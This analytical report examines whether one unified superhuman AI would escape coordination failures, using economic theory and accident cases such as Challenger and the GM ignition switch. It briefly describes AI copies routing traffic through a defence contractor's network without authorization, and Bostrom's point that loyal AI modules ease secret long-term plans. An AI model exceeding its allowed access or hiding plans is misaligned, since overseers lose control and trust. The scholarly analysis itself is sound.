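# Whether a Single Superhuman Mind Would Escape the Coordination Failures of Organizations

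## What coordination failure is, and why one mind might escape it

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that occurs because the parts of a system, though each competent at its own work, did not share information, align their actions or settle who was responsible. Sociologists, economists and accident investigators have studied such failures mainly in human organizations, such as companies, hospitals, armies and space agencies. Often someone in the organization had information that would have prevented the harm, but the decision went ahead anyway.

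A human organization consists of many people, each with a separate memory and separate interests. A sufficiently capable AI system might have one memory and one set of goals, and several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that it could then do the work of a large institution without the losses that come from dividing work among people. If they are right, a whole class of disasters could not happen to such a system. Whether they are right depends on which failures the argument covers and what counts as a single system.

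### How competent organizations fail

Dividing work among more people lets each person specialize further, but each must also coordinate with more colleagues. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a team that builds and documents a piece of software. Two people working side by side can both hold the whole design in mind, but twenty people in several subteams spend more of their time in meetings, lose meaning whenever they hand work over, and drift towards their own subteam's aims.

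The paper's economic model separates the skill of the workers from their ability to work together. In a firm of m workers, output per worker is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is competence, c is the workers' average capacity for coordination, and φ, which the paper sets at 7/4, governs the gain from dividing the work. For any c below 1, output per worker peaks at a size of φ/(1−c) − 1 and then falls. With c at 0.75 the best firm has six members; with c at 0.9 it has about sixteen. L does not appear in the expression for the best size. More skilful workers produce more, but they do not make a larger firm workable, and this is the economist's version of the observation that a body full of experts can still function badly. Imas and colleagues concede that the formula is a little ad hoc, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

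Their c combines shared norms, the cost of communication and the friction between people with different aims into one number. That may be good enough for predicting the size of firms, but it is not good enough for understanding accidents, because these factors go wrong in different ways and call for different remedies.

Two terms from the study of organizations help explain coordination failure. Siloed knowledge is information that one part of an organization holds and another part needs but cannot get. Structural secrecy is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organization's division of labour, reporting rules and specialised language hide information without anyone intending it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan developed the idea in a long study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched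 after managers at the booster's manufacturer had overruled their engineers' warning about cold weather. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her 1996 book for people who work on patient safety, lists among the causes the dispersal of knowledge into silos and a tendency towards secrecy inside them. The official commission held that middle managers had suppressed information, but Vaughan's own *Theorizing disaster* (2004) concluded that the secrecy lay in the organization's structure and not in individuals.

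A competent organization can fail because information does not get passed on. NASA's review before each launch had four tiers. Vaughan reports that engineers at the lowest tier brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day, but that by the top tier the case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out. This could happen without anyone lying, because each level summarized for the next. Outside safety regulators depended on the same people for information, and heard of a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious. Some knowledge is also hard to pass on, since a skilled person often cannot put into words everything that goes into a judgement.

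An organization can also have the information it needs and give it too little weight. Vaughan writes that everyone concerned knew the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters were being damaged, and that the question was how they defined the risk. When a damaged seal was followed by a repair and several clean flights, the problem looked under control. When damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because it has not yet caused harm. More reporting might not have helped, since the damage had already been reported.

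Sometimes the parts of an organization want different things. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own aims, as when a manager protects their career at the firm's expense. Conflicting aims also distort information, because people have a motive to withhold or shade what they know. A buyer who truthfully tells a monopolist how much a product is worth to them will end up paying that price, so buyers don't tell. Departments competing for a budget have the same motive to withhold or shade information.

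Lastly, nobody may be responsible for the combined result. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes employees whose separate acts were each legitimate but together amounted to a legal violation that some of them knew nothing about. Accidents can happen the same way, even when everyone involved is honest and knows their own task perfectly well.

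These failures often occur together, and conflicts of interest commonly keep people from sharing information. The failures still need separating, because fixing one may not fix the others. Loyal staff have no motive to conceal information, but they will still leave things out when they must cut fifty pages to two. A perfect archive does not help when everyone has read a warning but nobody takes it seriously.

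### The argument from shared memory and shared goals

In this report, a unified mind is an agent that can draw on all its knowledge and goals in every decision it makes. It is unclear how closely any real system would fit this description. The case for a single AI is roughly as follows.

1. In every coordination failure at least one of four things has happened: information did not reach the decision, information reached it and received too little weight, the parts had conflicting interests, or nobody was responsible for the whole.
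2. A unified mind has one memory, so whatever it has learned anywhere is available to each decision.
3. A unified mind gives each available fact the weight that the fact deserves.
4. A unified mind has one set of goals, so no part of it gains by withholding or distorting anything.
5. A unified mind takes all the decisions itself, so responsibility cannot fall between parties.
6. A superhuman AI would be a unified mind.
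7. Therefore a superhuman AI would not suffer coordination failures.

Even if the conclusion holds, a single mind could still cause a disaster through ignorance, bad reasoning or bad goals. The premises about memory and goals follow almost directly from the definition. The premise about weight is less secure, because a mind can have a fact available and still not use it well, as happened among people with the damaged seals. Whether a superhuman AI would be a unified mind at all is an engineering question that no definition can settle.

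Most arguments that a single mind might escape coordination failures concern goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems hold human-run organizations back as they grow. He says an AI system might avoid some of these problems because its modules, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole. Perfectly loyal parts would also make it easier for the system to pursue secret plans over a long period, since rivals would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. Bostrom's claim leaves open that the modules might have preferences of their own.

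Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, reached a similar position from the theory of the firm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a person in all areas. Large firms have economies of scale, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size. A company whose workers were all AGIs aligned with its chief executive would eliminate almost all of the internal costs that come from differences in values, including monitoring and auditing, costly signals of good faith, and trades that fail because neither side trusts the other. Such companies could grow much larger. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy, and expected some governments to notice this. The copies would not need explicit mathematical goals, so long as they all served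 the same person's intentions.

Bostrom and Dai are both writing about scale and power, not accidents. Bostrom considers how a leading AI project could pull further ahead while keeping its secrets, and Dai considers how big firms and states might become. Concluding that an organization able to grow without limit would also avoid coordination disasters takes a further, substantial inference. Audits and office politics make a firm slow and expensive without necessarily making it dangerous. A firm may also coordinate well enough to become enormous and still, on one occasion, misread a warning. The inference would be safe if divergent interests caused most such disasters, but neither writer gives evidence on whether they do, and in Vaughan's account the NASA managers and engineers who accepted the damaged seals as a tolerable risk had agreed with one another for years.

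In the comments under Dai's post, Rohin Shah objected that alignment removes principal-agent problems but not the difficulties that arise when different parts hold different information. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan, if it had one, was too large and complicated to grasp, not that his goals differed from the company's. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take too much effort even if every agent were perfectly loyal. Dai answered that copies with the same values can ask each other for information and expect honest answers, and that the technical difficulty of moving information seemed a much smaller problem than distrust. Shah came to agree that differing interests cause the larger problems. Dai kept some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that agents with perfectly matched values could still coordinate quite poorly, though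 Hanson never explained why.

Dai probably had the better argument about efficiency, which was the question they were discussing, but Shah's objection matters more for accidents. A drawback that is small on average may still be decisive when one missing fact matters, and a copy that doesn't know a relevant fact exists won't know to ask for it. Dai also proposed, following Hanson, that a giant firm could let its divisions run almost as separate companies while a chief executive looked for the rare chances to gain by coordinating them. That may well be efficient, but it would leave the divisions in silos.

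Imas and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of the argument. They write that human organizations run into diminishing returns for at least three reasons: attention and memory are finite, much knowledge is tacit and loses detail when people pass it on, and people look after their own careers. AI agents that are copies of one model need not face these limits, because they can share their complete working state and pursue a common objective. This supports the premises about both memory and goals, though the paper is about the size of firms. For such agents, the paper's coordination number could in principle exceed 1, a level called "supercooperative", and output per worker would then rise with every addition to the firm.

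### Three meanings of "a single mind"

Judging the claim that a superhuman AI would be a unified mind requires knowing a little about how AI models run. Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that define it and are the same in every copy. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and context. The context window is the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at one time. When a long job is about to overflow the window, the system may use compaction, which replaces the working record with a shorter summary so that the instance can continue. An instance may also hand part of its task to another instance, called a subagent, which works in its own context and sends back a result.

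The argument is strongest when the single mind is one instance with one context. The process that makes the decision has access to every fact in the context, and it has no colleague to deceive, wait for, or share responsibility with. The premise about weight remains doubtful, because the instance may not make proper use of everything in its context. Facts that do not fit in the context window are also unavailable, and compaction repeats within one instance the step that reduced a thick package of charts to two pages. The summary's writer and reader have the same weights and the same task, which ought to help, but whatever the summary omits is still gone from the context.

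People also use "one mind" to mean many instances of the same weights. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a 2030 scenario in which a household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. Other companies' systems join in. Three months later federal agents arrive because some AI in the group routed the traffic through a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which one authorized it. The paper considers whether the assistant and its copies are one agent, since they began identical, or eighteen, each with its own task and memory. In coordination, they behave like eighteen. The shared weights give them the same general knowledge and habits of expression, which is an advantage over eighteen strangers. But what a copy has learned since it started running is in its own context, and the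 others don't have it unless the copy passes it on. The group therefore has the familiar organizational problem of siloed knowledge, and the untraceable authorization is another old problem, a chain in which nobody answers for the whole.

Shared weights do not guarantee shared goals either. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system's objectives emerge from its training, its operator's instructions, its user's requests and its accumulated memories. Copies can differ in the last three, so a group of them might share goals, compete or do some of each. Dai claims only that copies of one AGI have the same values, "or are at least much closer to this" than different people are. He also thought that a copy could specialize in one field and probably keep its values. As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company run by AIs, whose AI managers would review delegations, run audits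 and test any new subagent before trusting it. Dai expected such monitoring costs to vanish. But he assumes AGIs that are already aligned with one person, while Arbel and colleagues assume that alignment may never be solved. The argument from identical weights works only under Dai's assumption.

In the most ambitious sense, a single mind means many instances that share both memory and goals. Imas and colleagues imagine thousands of parallel instances that explore different branches of a problem and share verified results in real time. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, goes further. It describes a central AI, modelled on the head of Google, that runs the firm by sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing everything they learn. Today's chief executive sees filtered reports, whereas in the automated firm all the experience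 of millions of copies would be shared and "given due consideration". That phrase assumes, without argument, that the central AI would give each piece of information the weight it deserves. The essay rates itself as 25% likely to be roughly right, and some of its details conflict with the idea of a single mind. The specialized copies are distilled, meaning that they are separate models trained to reproduce the large model's abilities, so their weights would differ from its weights. A footnote suggests that instances may do better to communicate through a narrow channel of discrete symbols, because this forces them to compress information into insight. That may be true, but compression always leaves something out, and the sender must choose what to omit before anyone knows which details will matter.

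If a shared memory holds more than fits in one context window, each instance also has to work from a selection, and its decisions can draw on the shared knowledge only as well as that selection allows. Human institutions have a similar problem. NASA valued record-keeping highly, and Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 catalogued pages of its documents, yet having the records did not settle how people read them. Machines search faster than people, so this example is little evidence of how large the problem would be for them, but it does show that sharing one store of information does not make its users one mind.

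AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains that Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and that corporations come nearest to the collective kind. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because such work divides into many parallel pieces. A superhuman AI might be a single instance if it excelled in quality, thinking better thoughts one at a time, but it would probably have to be in many places at once to take over the work of a large institution.

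Writers on future superhuman AI mostly describe many agents working together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the coordination of many AGI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence. Its extreme case is copies of a single base agent that communicate at very high bandwidth. Developers already build small versions of such collectives. Arbel and colleagues quote the makers of Kimi K2.5, who advertise that the model can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. Imas and colleagues find that current teams of AI agents coordinate poorly. They regard it as an empirical question whether and when the coordination number of AI will pass 1, the threshold above which output per worker keeps rising as a firm grows.

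## Accident investigations: would one mind with all the facts have acted differently?

After an accident, investigators can usually collect documents that no one in the organization had seen together. Their reports can therefore help show whether the decision would have changed if one competent person, no cleverer than those involved, had read every document the organization held at the time. If that person would have prevented the accident, the harm came from dividing knowledge among people, and a mind with one memory should avoid it. If they might have made the same decision, prevention depended on better judgement. A superhuman AI might also have better judgement, but that would come from its ability rather than from being a single mind.

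### Challenger: facts that stopped halfway up

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. The joint was about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, compared with 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight.

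The Rogers Commission found that the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent problems with the booster seals. They also did not know that the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. The commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched that day if they had known all the facts.

NASA's review had four tiers. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV, the Marshall Space Flight Center managers who oversaw the boosters were at Level III, shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, at headquarters, was at Level I. Thiokol's advice reached Level III on the evening before the launch and went no further. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night, but talked about rough seas that might keep ships from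 recovering the spent boosters. He testified that he didn't mention the seals because he considered them a Level III issue that had been resolved. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all said they had not heard of the objection. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about it.

Aldrich, Moore and Thomas had been missing information about the seals since well before that night. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. None of the three knew about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness papers for Challenger, several inches thick, did not mention the seals. Aldrich listed other ways he might have learned of the problem. Headquarters and Marshall had reviewed the seals together the previous summer without going through his office, and the money for new booster casings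 to test had also bypassed him.

Managers' testimony after a disaster needs some caution, because each had reason to believe that he would have acted well. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F, and he saw the fax in which the company reversed its position. He told neither Aldrich nor Moore, partly because he was outside their reporting line and partly because colleagues had told him that everyone now agreed. He said later that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the launch. He might not have learned that from documents alone, because the engineers had kept up their opposition in a company discussion with the telephone line muted, and the fax that followed bore only a manager's signature.

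Still, a single reader would probably have stopped this launch, or at least delayed it. That reader would have seen the original advice, the sudden reversal and the six waivers together, and would have been unlikely to mistake them for a local matter that had already been settled.

### Managers who heard the objection

The Marshall managers are a harder case because they heard the engineers' full argument. In a teleconference that began at about 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers went through 14 charts and recommended waiting for warmer weather. Roger Boisjoly, their seal specialist, feared that cold rubber would respond too slowly to close the joint. NASA officials asked him to quantify the risk, and he could not. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the backup ring would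 hold, and that imposing a new 53°F limit on the eve of a launch might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

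The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. If that is right, the cause was a conflict of interest, and a mind with one set of goals would have had no customer to please. Lund gave a different explanation. He said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but that evening they found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not. A single mind with every relevant document could make the same error if it treated going ahead as the default and demanded proof of danger before stopping.

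The documents contained evidence both that the O-rings would seal and that they would not. Thiokol had tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut 0.125 inches out of it, and Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring worked, though not in a real joint. But the Rogers Commission also described an experiment in which Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as a firing booster would. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. A booster's joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. A careful reader would have given great weight to this experiment, and Thiokol had sent the results to Marshall five months before the launch.

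### The flights without damage

Part of the argument that night was about whether cold mattered at all. Boisjoly pointed to the 53°F flight, after which he had found coal-black grease between the rings. Someone replied that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Both were comparing flights on which something had gone wrong.

The Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only for shuttle flights with heat damage to the seals. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the undamaged flights were included. Three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below.

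A short calculation gives an idea of how strong the pattern was. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. There was a rival explanation, because in early 1984 NASA had raised the air pressure with which it checked these joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and all four cold flights came after the change. But among the fifteen flights since then, six had damage, including the four coldest, and the same calculation gives about one in 90. Both figures overstate the case a little, since the dividing line between warm and cold comes from the same data. They also leave out the joint at the booster's nozzle, which often suffered damage in warm weather too.

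NASA and Thiokol both had these numbers, and the Commission found that neither had made the comparison. Nobody had hidden the undamaged flights. Boisjoly and his colleagues badly wanted evidence that cold was dangerous, but they still did not think to count them. The reader in the test would also have to think of it, so having every document does not settle what would have happened. Later sections cover how often AI models fail to combine facts they already have.

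### How damage came to seem normal

By January 1986 NASA and Thiokol had been seeing damaged seals for more than four years and had grown used to them, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly where they had expected it to close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol disagreed and NASA kept it. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. The review for the next flight did not discuss the damage. A year later Marshall reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, so that a single failure could destroy the vehicle, but its managers still relied on the second ring in all but the worst cases.

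When the damage returned in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing. The reviewers accepted further damage because of that margin of about 5 per cent. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring kept the gas in. NASA blamed the leak check, raised the test pressure and continued to fly.

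Each accepted case widened what the engineers called their data base of past experience, and NASA's tracking system followed up only the problems that fell outside it. Once the booster staff had stopped classing erosion as an anomaly, they no longer filed the anomaly reports that would have gone to Aldrich. Their mistaken judgement therefore partly explains why senior managers were not told. Better access to the reporting system would have helped Aldrich little, because the people who filled it in no longer thought that the damage belonged there.

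Some of the history did reach NASA headquarters, in a detailed August 1985 briefing where Thiokol and Marshall listed all the earlier damage. They called the lack of a good second seal the most critical concern but said it was safe to keep flying if certain checks were made. The Commission judged that this briefing alone should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight.

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. Each safe return was some evidence of safety, but NASA treated it as much stronger evidence than it was. If every flight with damage to the joints between segments had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of seven such flights all returning would have been 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The joint could therefore have been very dangerous despite the record up to January 1986. A single mind that did this arithmetic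 would not have been reassured, but one that learned more crudely, growing a little more confident after each success, would have come to accept the risk just as NASA did, even without being divided into departments.

Vaughan disagreed with the Commission about what managers believed, as well as about secrecy. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's official history of Marshall, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled. Lecture slides on her work from UNESP, a Brazilian university, describe her as seeing the launch as a mistake made by rational calculation within the organization's own rules. She drew largely on the same archive, listing among her sources the NASA documents and interviews that the Commission had used. Two careful readers of the same documents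 can therefore disagree about what the managers believed.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, 17 years after it received the Rogers Commission's findings. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how Vaughan applied the same idea to foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing, which engineers had also come to regard as normal. She wrote most of the chapter on this history in the investigators' report.

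### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because a jolt could knock the ignition switch out of its "run" position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. At least 13 people had died. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken eleven years to act. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*.

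Much of this looks like siloed knowledge. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) reports Valukas's findings that lawyers had failed to heed warnings of possible punitive damages and that senior officials knew few details. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said in a speech published by Automotive World that individuals had repeatedly failed to disclose critical information, and that she believed the company would have dealt with the matter appropriately if they had disclosed it. Her claim resembles the Rogers Commission's about NASA, but Barra was defending the company she ran.

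The engineers knew that the switch was faulty. In November 2004 they took possible solutions to two committees, which did nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. But they had misjudged what the fault meant. Staff generally did not regard a stall in a moving car as a safety problem, because the driver could still steer to the side of the road, according to a passage of the Valukas report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. A reader who shared that assumption could have read every complaint and dismissed them all as inconveniences.

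One mind would still have had an advantage here. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that a judge had ruled against GM in 1976 over a defect that caused loss of power on the road, and that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. GM's legal history contradicted its engineers' assumption, and a mind that knew both would have had good reason to question it.

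The switch went through what Valukas called "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not work out who had made the decisions, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Barra described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. A single decision-maker could still have delayed, but not because committees were waiting for each other.

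For GM, the test probably understates what a real single mind could have known. The Vindicator reports that GM's employees were reluctant to put safety concerns on paper, so some of what they knew may be missing from the 41 million documents. A single mind would have known about those concerns even if they were never written down.

### Mars Climate Orbiter and Louis Slotin

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 fits the argument for a single mind better than the two larger cases do. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied software that gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected newton-seconds, as the specification required. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The errors added up over the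 nine-month flight, and the spacecraft entered the atmosphere of Mars far lower than planned.

Neither team gained anything from the mismatch in units, and each was competent in its own. Anyone who compared the specification with the software could have found the mismatch. The navigators had noticed that the trajectory did not quite fit their model, but they raised this informally and nobody made sure they got an answer. NASA's investigators listed poor communication between the project's groups as a contributing cause. A single mind that had written both programs might still have made a unit error, as programmers working alone do, but it would not have had to guess another team's conventions.

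By contrast, one expert held the relevant facts in an accident at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. On 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core close to the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. He lowered a beryllium shell over the core and kept one edge raised with the blade of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin flipped the shell off at once, but he had already received a dose of radiation that killed him nine days later.

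Slotin was expert in this procedure and knew what would happen if the gap closed. He also knew that a colleague, Harry Daghlian, had died the previous year after an accident with the same core. He did not need information or permission from anyone, and he stood closest to the danger. He had done the demonstration many times without harm. This looks like normalization of deviance in one person, although the laboratory around him tolerated the method. A machine might not let a screwdriver slip, but the worse error was choosing a method in which one slip could kill, and Slotin made that choice with all the facts he needed.

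### The causes compared

The table sorts the main contributing causes by the four failure types set out earlier: missing information, too little weight, conflicting interests and no clear responsibility. Several causes could fit more than one type, and the last column is a judgement.

| Case | Contributing cause | Failure type | Would one reader of every document have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
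| Challenger | Senior managers did not know of the advice against a cold launch | Missing information | Very probably |
| Challenger | Marshall managers heard the objection and went ahead | Too little weight | Unclear |
| Challenger | The comparison left out undamaged flights | Too little weight | Only by thinking to count them |
| Challenger | Thiokol reversed its advice under pressure from its customer | Conflicting interests | Probably, with no customer to please |
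| GM switch | Legal and engineering knowledge stayed apart | Missing information | Probably |
| GM switch | Staff did not see stalling as dangerous | Too little weight | Unclear |
| GM switch | Committees passed the problem around | No clear responsibility | Probably, and sooner |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Two teams used different units | Missing information | Probably |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Nobody followed up the navigators' doubts | No clear responsibility | Probably |
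| Slotin | He relied on a method with no margin for a slip | Too little weight | No, he already had the facts |

The reader does well on missing information, conflicting interests and unclear responsibility. The doubtful answers are all about how much weight to give the evidence. This is partly because the test supplies documents and leaves the reader's judgement unchanged. But the results still show that the argument from a single memory covers only some of the causes of even one accident.

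### Why the case reports may mislead

All these judgements benefit from hindsight. A superhuman mind could have read every warning, but it would still have had to decide which ones mattered. Valukas's team searched 41 million documents knowing that the answer concerned an ignition switch. A reader in 2004 would not have known that, and the relevant memos would have been mixed in with papers about other parts and other cars. A reader at NASA would have had the same difficulty. Mulloy testified that his level worked through many problems that it never reported to Aldrich or Moore. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver allowing the shuttle to fly without a dependable backup seal, recalled that the booster had seemed one of the least worrying parts of the programme.

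The cases are also all failures. Mulloy waived the same launch constraint for six shuttle flights that returned safely. If one of them had failed, its investigators would have found the same poor communication, but because they succeeded, no commission examined how NASA had decided to launch them. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan calling Challenger "the most well-recorded disaster ever", which helps to explain why writers on organizations return to it so often, but a well-documented accident need not be typical. Investigators also rarely write about times when a division of labour prevented harm because a second group with a different job noticed what the first had missed. Boisjoly's objection nearly prevented the Challenger accident in this way. If one mind had designed the joint, accepted the damage and scheduled the launch, there might have been no objection.

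No investigation had a comparison group. To show that a unified mind would have fewer disasters, researchers would need to compare similar projects run by divided organizations and by single agents with the same knowledge, including both successes and failures. No such comparison exists for people. Researchers can come closer with AI models by giving one model all the facts and dividing the same facts among several copies.

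## Theory: what shared goals fix and what limits remain

Economists can model an organization whose members all want the same result, keep everything else the same, and work out what the organization still loses. Nobody can rerun a real event this way, such as the evening before the Challenger launch with a contractor that had no customer to please. Losses that disappear in the model came from conflicting goals, while those that remain came from members knowing different things or having to act before they could compare notes. To escape coordination failures, a unified mind would have to be free of both conflicting goals and these limits on sharing information.

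### What conflicting goals cost

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave economists their standard account of what conflicting goals cost. It adds up three costs of the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person (the principal) delegates decisions to another (the agent). The principal pays for monitoring, which includes budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. The agent may pay for bonding, which means guaranteeing not to harm the principal or to compensate them for any harm. The residual loss is the cost of the bad decisions that still get made.

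The residual loss rarely falls to zero, because a sensible principal stops checking when the next check would cost more than it saved. Suppose a careless manager costs a shop owner £10,000 a year. An audit for £2,000 cuts the loss to £4,000, and a second audit at the same price would cut it only to £3,000. The owner buys one audit, and the agency cost is £6,000. Jensen and Meckling thought such costs arise in every cooperative effort, including the writing of their own paper, and at every level of management.

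If the manager wanted exactly what the owner wanted, the owner would not need the audit and would avoid much of the loss. Pratt and Zeckhauser write that people who fully share interests have an automatic incentive to cooperate, subject to any limits on passing information. This is the best-supported part of the case for a single mind, and it also applies to many copies of one model to the extent that they share the same goals.

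Shared goals alone would not produce the whole saving, because an owner who cannot tell whether the manager is loyal will keep paying for audits. Audits can also catch honest mistakes, like the mismatched units that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. If a firm of AI copies abolished inspection because no copy had a reason to cheat, it would stop catching those mistakes too.

### Losing control down a chain of command

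In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson described a loss of control that looks like disobedience but can happen without it. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints much of his argument, which begins with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain, with each person working only from the previous version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions were reversed. A drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn. The participants might still be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

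A hierarchy is a chain of this kind. If 90% of an instruction survives the first step and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% reaches the workers. When the same fraction α survives every step, an organization with n levels delivers

α^(n−1)

of what its head intended. Suppose that each manager has ten subordinates and α is 0.9. A firm with 1,000 production workers needs four levels, and 73% of the head's intentions reach the bottom. With a million workers it needs seven levels, and only 53% get through. Raising α to 0.99 would bring the larger firm up to 94%. In Williamson's model there is a best size for any α below 1, and it grows as α rises.

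He also gave a reason unrelated to retelling. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can take in reports from a new division only by following the old ones less closely.

Williamson wrote that control loss exists even when subordinates' objectives match their superiors' perfectly. Conflicting objectives make it worse. Bartlett's participants, for example, turned a drawing of an owl into a cat, though none of them stood to gain from the change.

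Computers also remove part of the loss from retelling. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide each retelling into formulating a message, transmitting it, receiving it and remembering it. A computer can transmit and store a text without altering a character. Errors can still arise when one instance words a message and another interprets it, and summarizing adds more. But an instance five levels down need not rely on the retold version if it can open the original instruction. Williamson assumed that lost detail is never restored, which does not hold when instances share an archive. The archive helps less with overload at the top, because no instance with a limited context window can read every report from a million subordinates.

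Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn extend the theory to argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. As control weakens, the head also loses the information needed to work out what has gone wrong. They support this with a computer simulation, which shows what would happen if communication decayed as they assume. That assumption looks too pessimistic for a system that can reread its original messages.

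### Teams that want the same thing

The economist Jacob Marschak separated the problem of information from the problem of motive by assuming that everyone in an organization shares one goal. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), he proposed studying a simple form of organization he called a team, whose members have this common goal but take different actions and have different information. Marschak and Roy Radner later developed this into a general theory, and Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) sets out the steps. At first, nobody knows certain features of the world, but everyone agrees on how likely each possibility is. Each member then learns something about some of those features and makes a decision that can depend only on what that member has learned. The problem is to choose all the members' decision rules together, in advance, to get the best average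 result.

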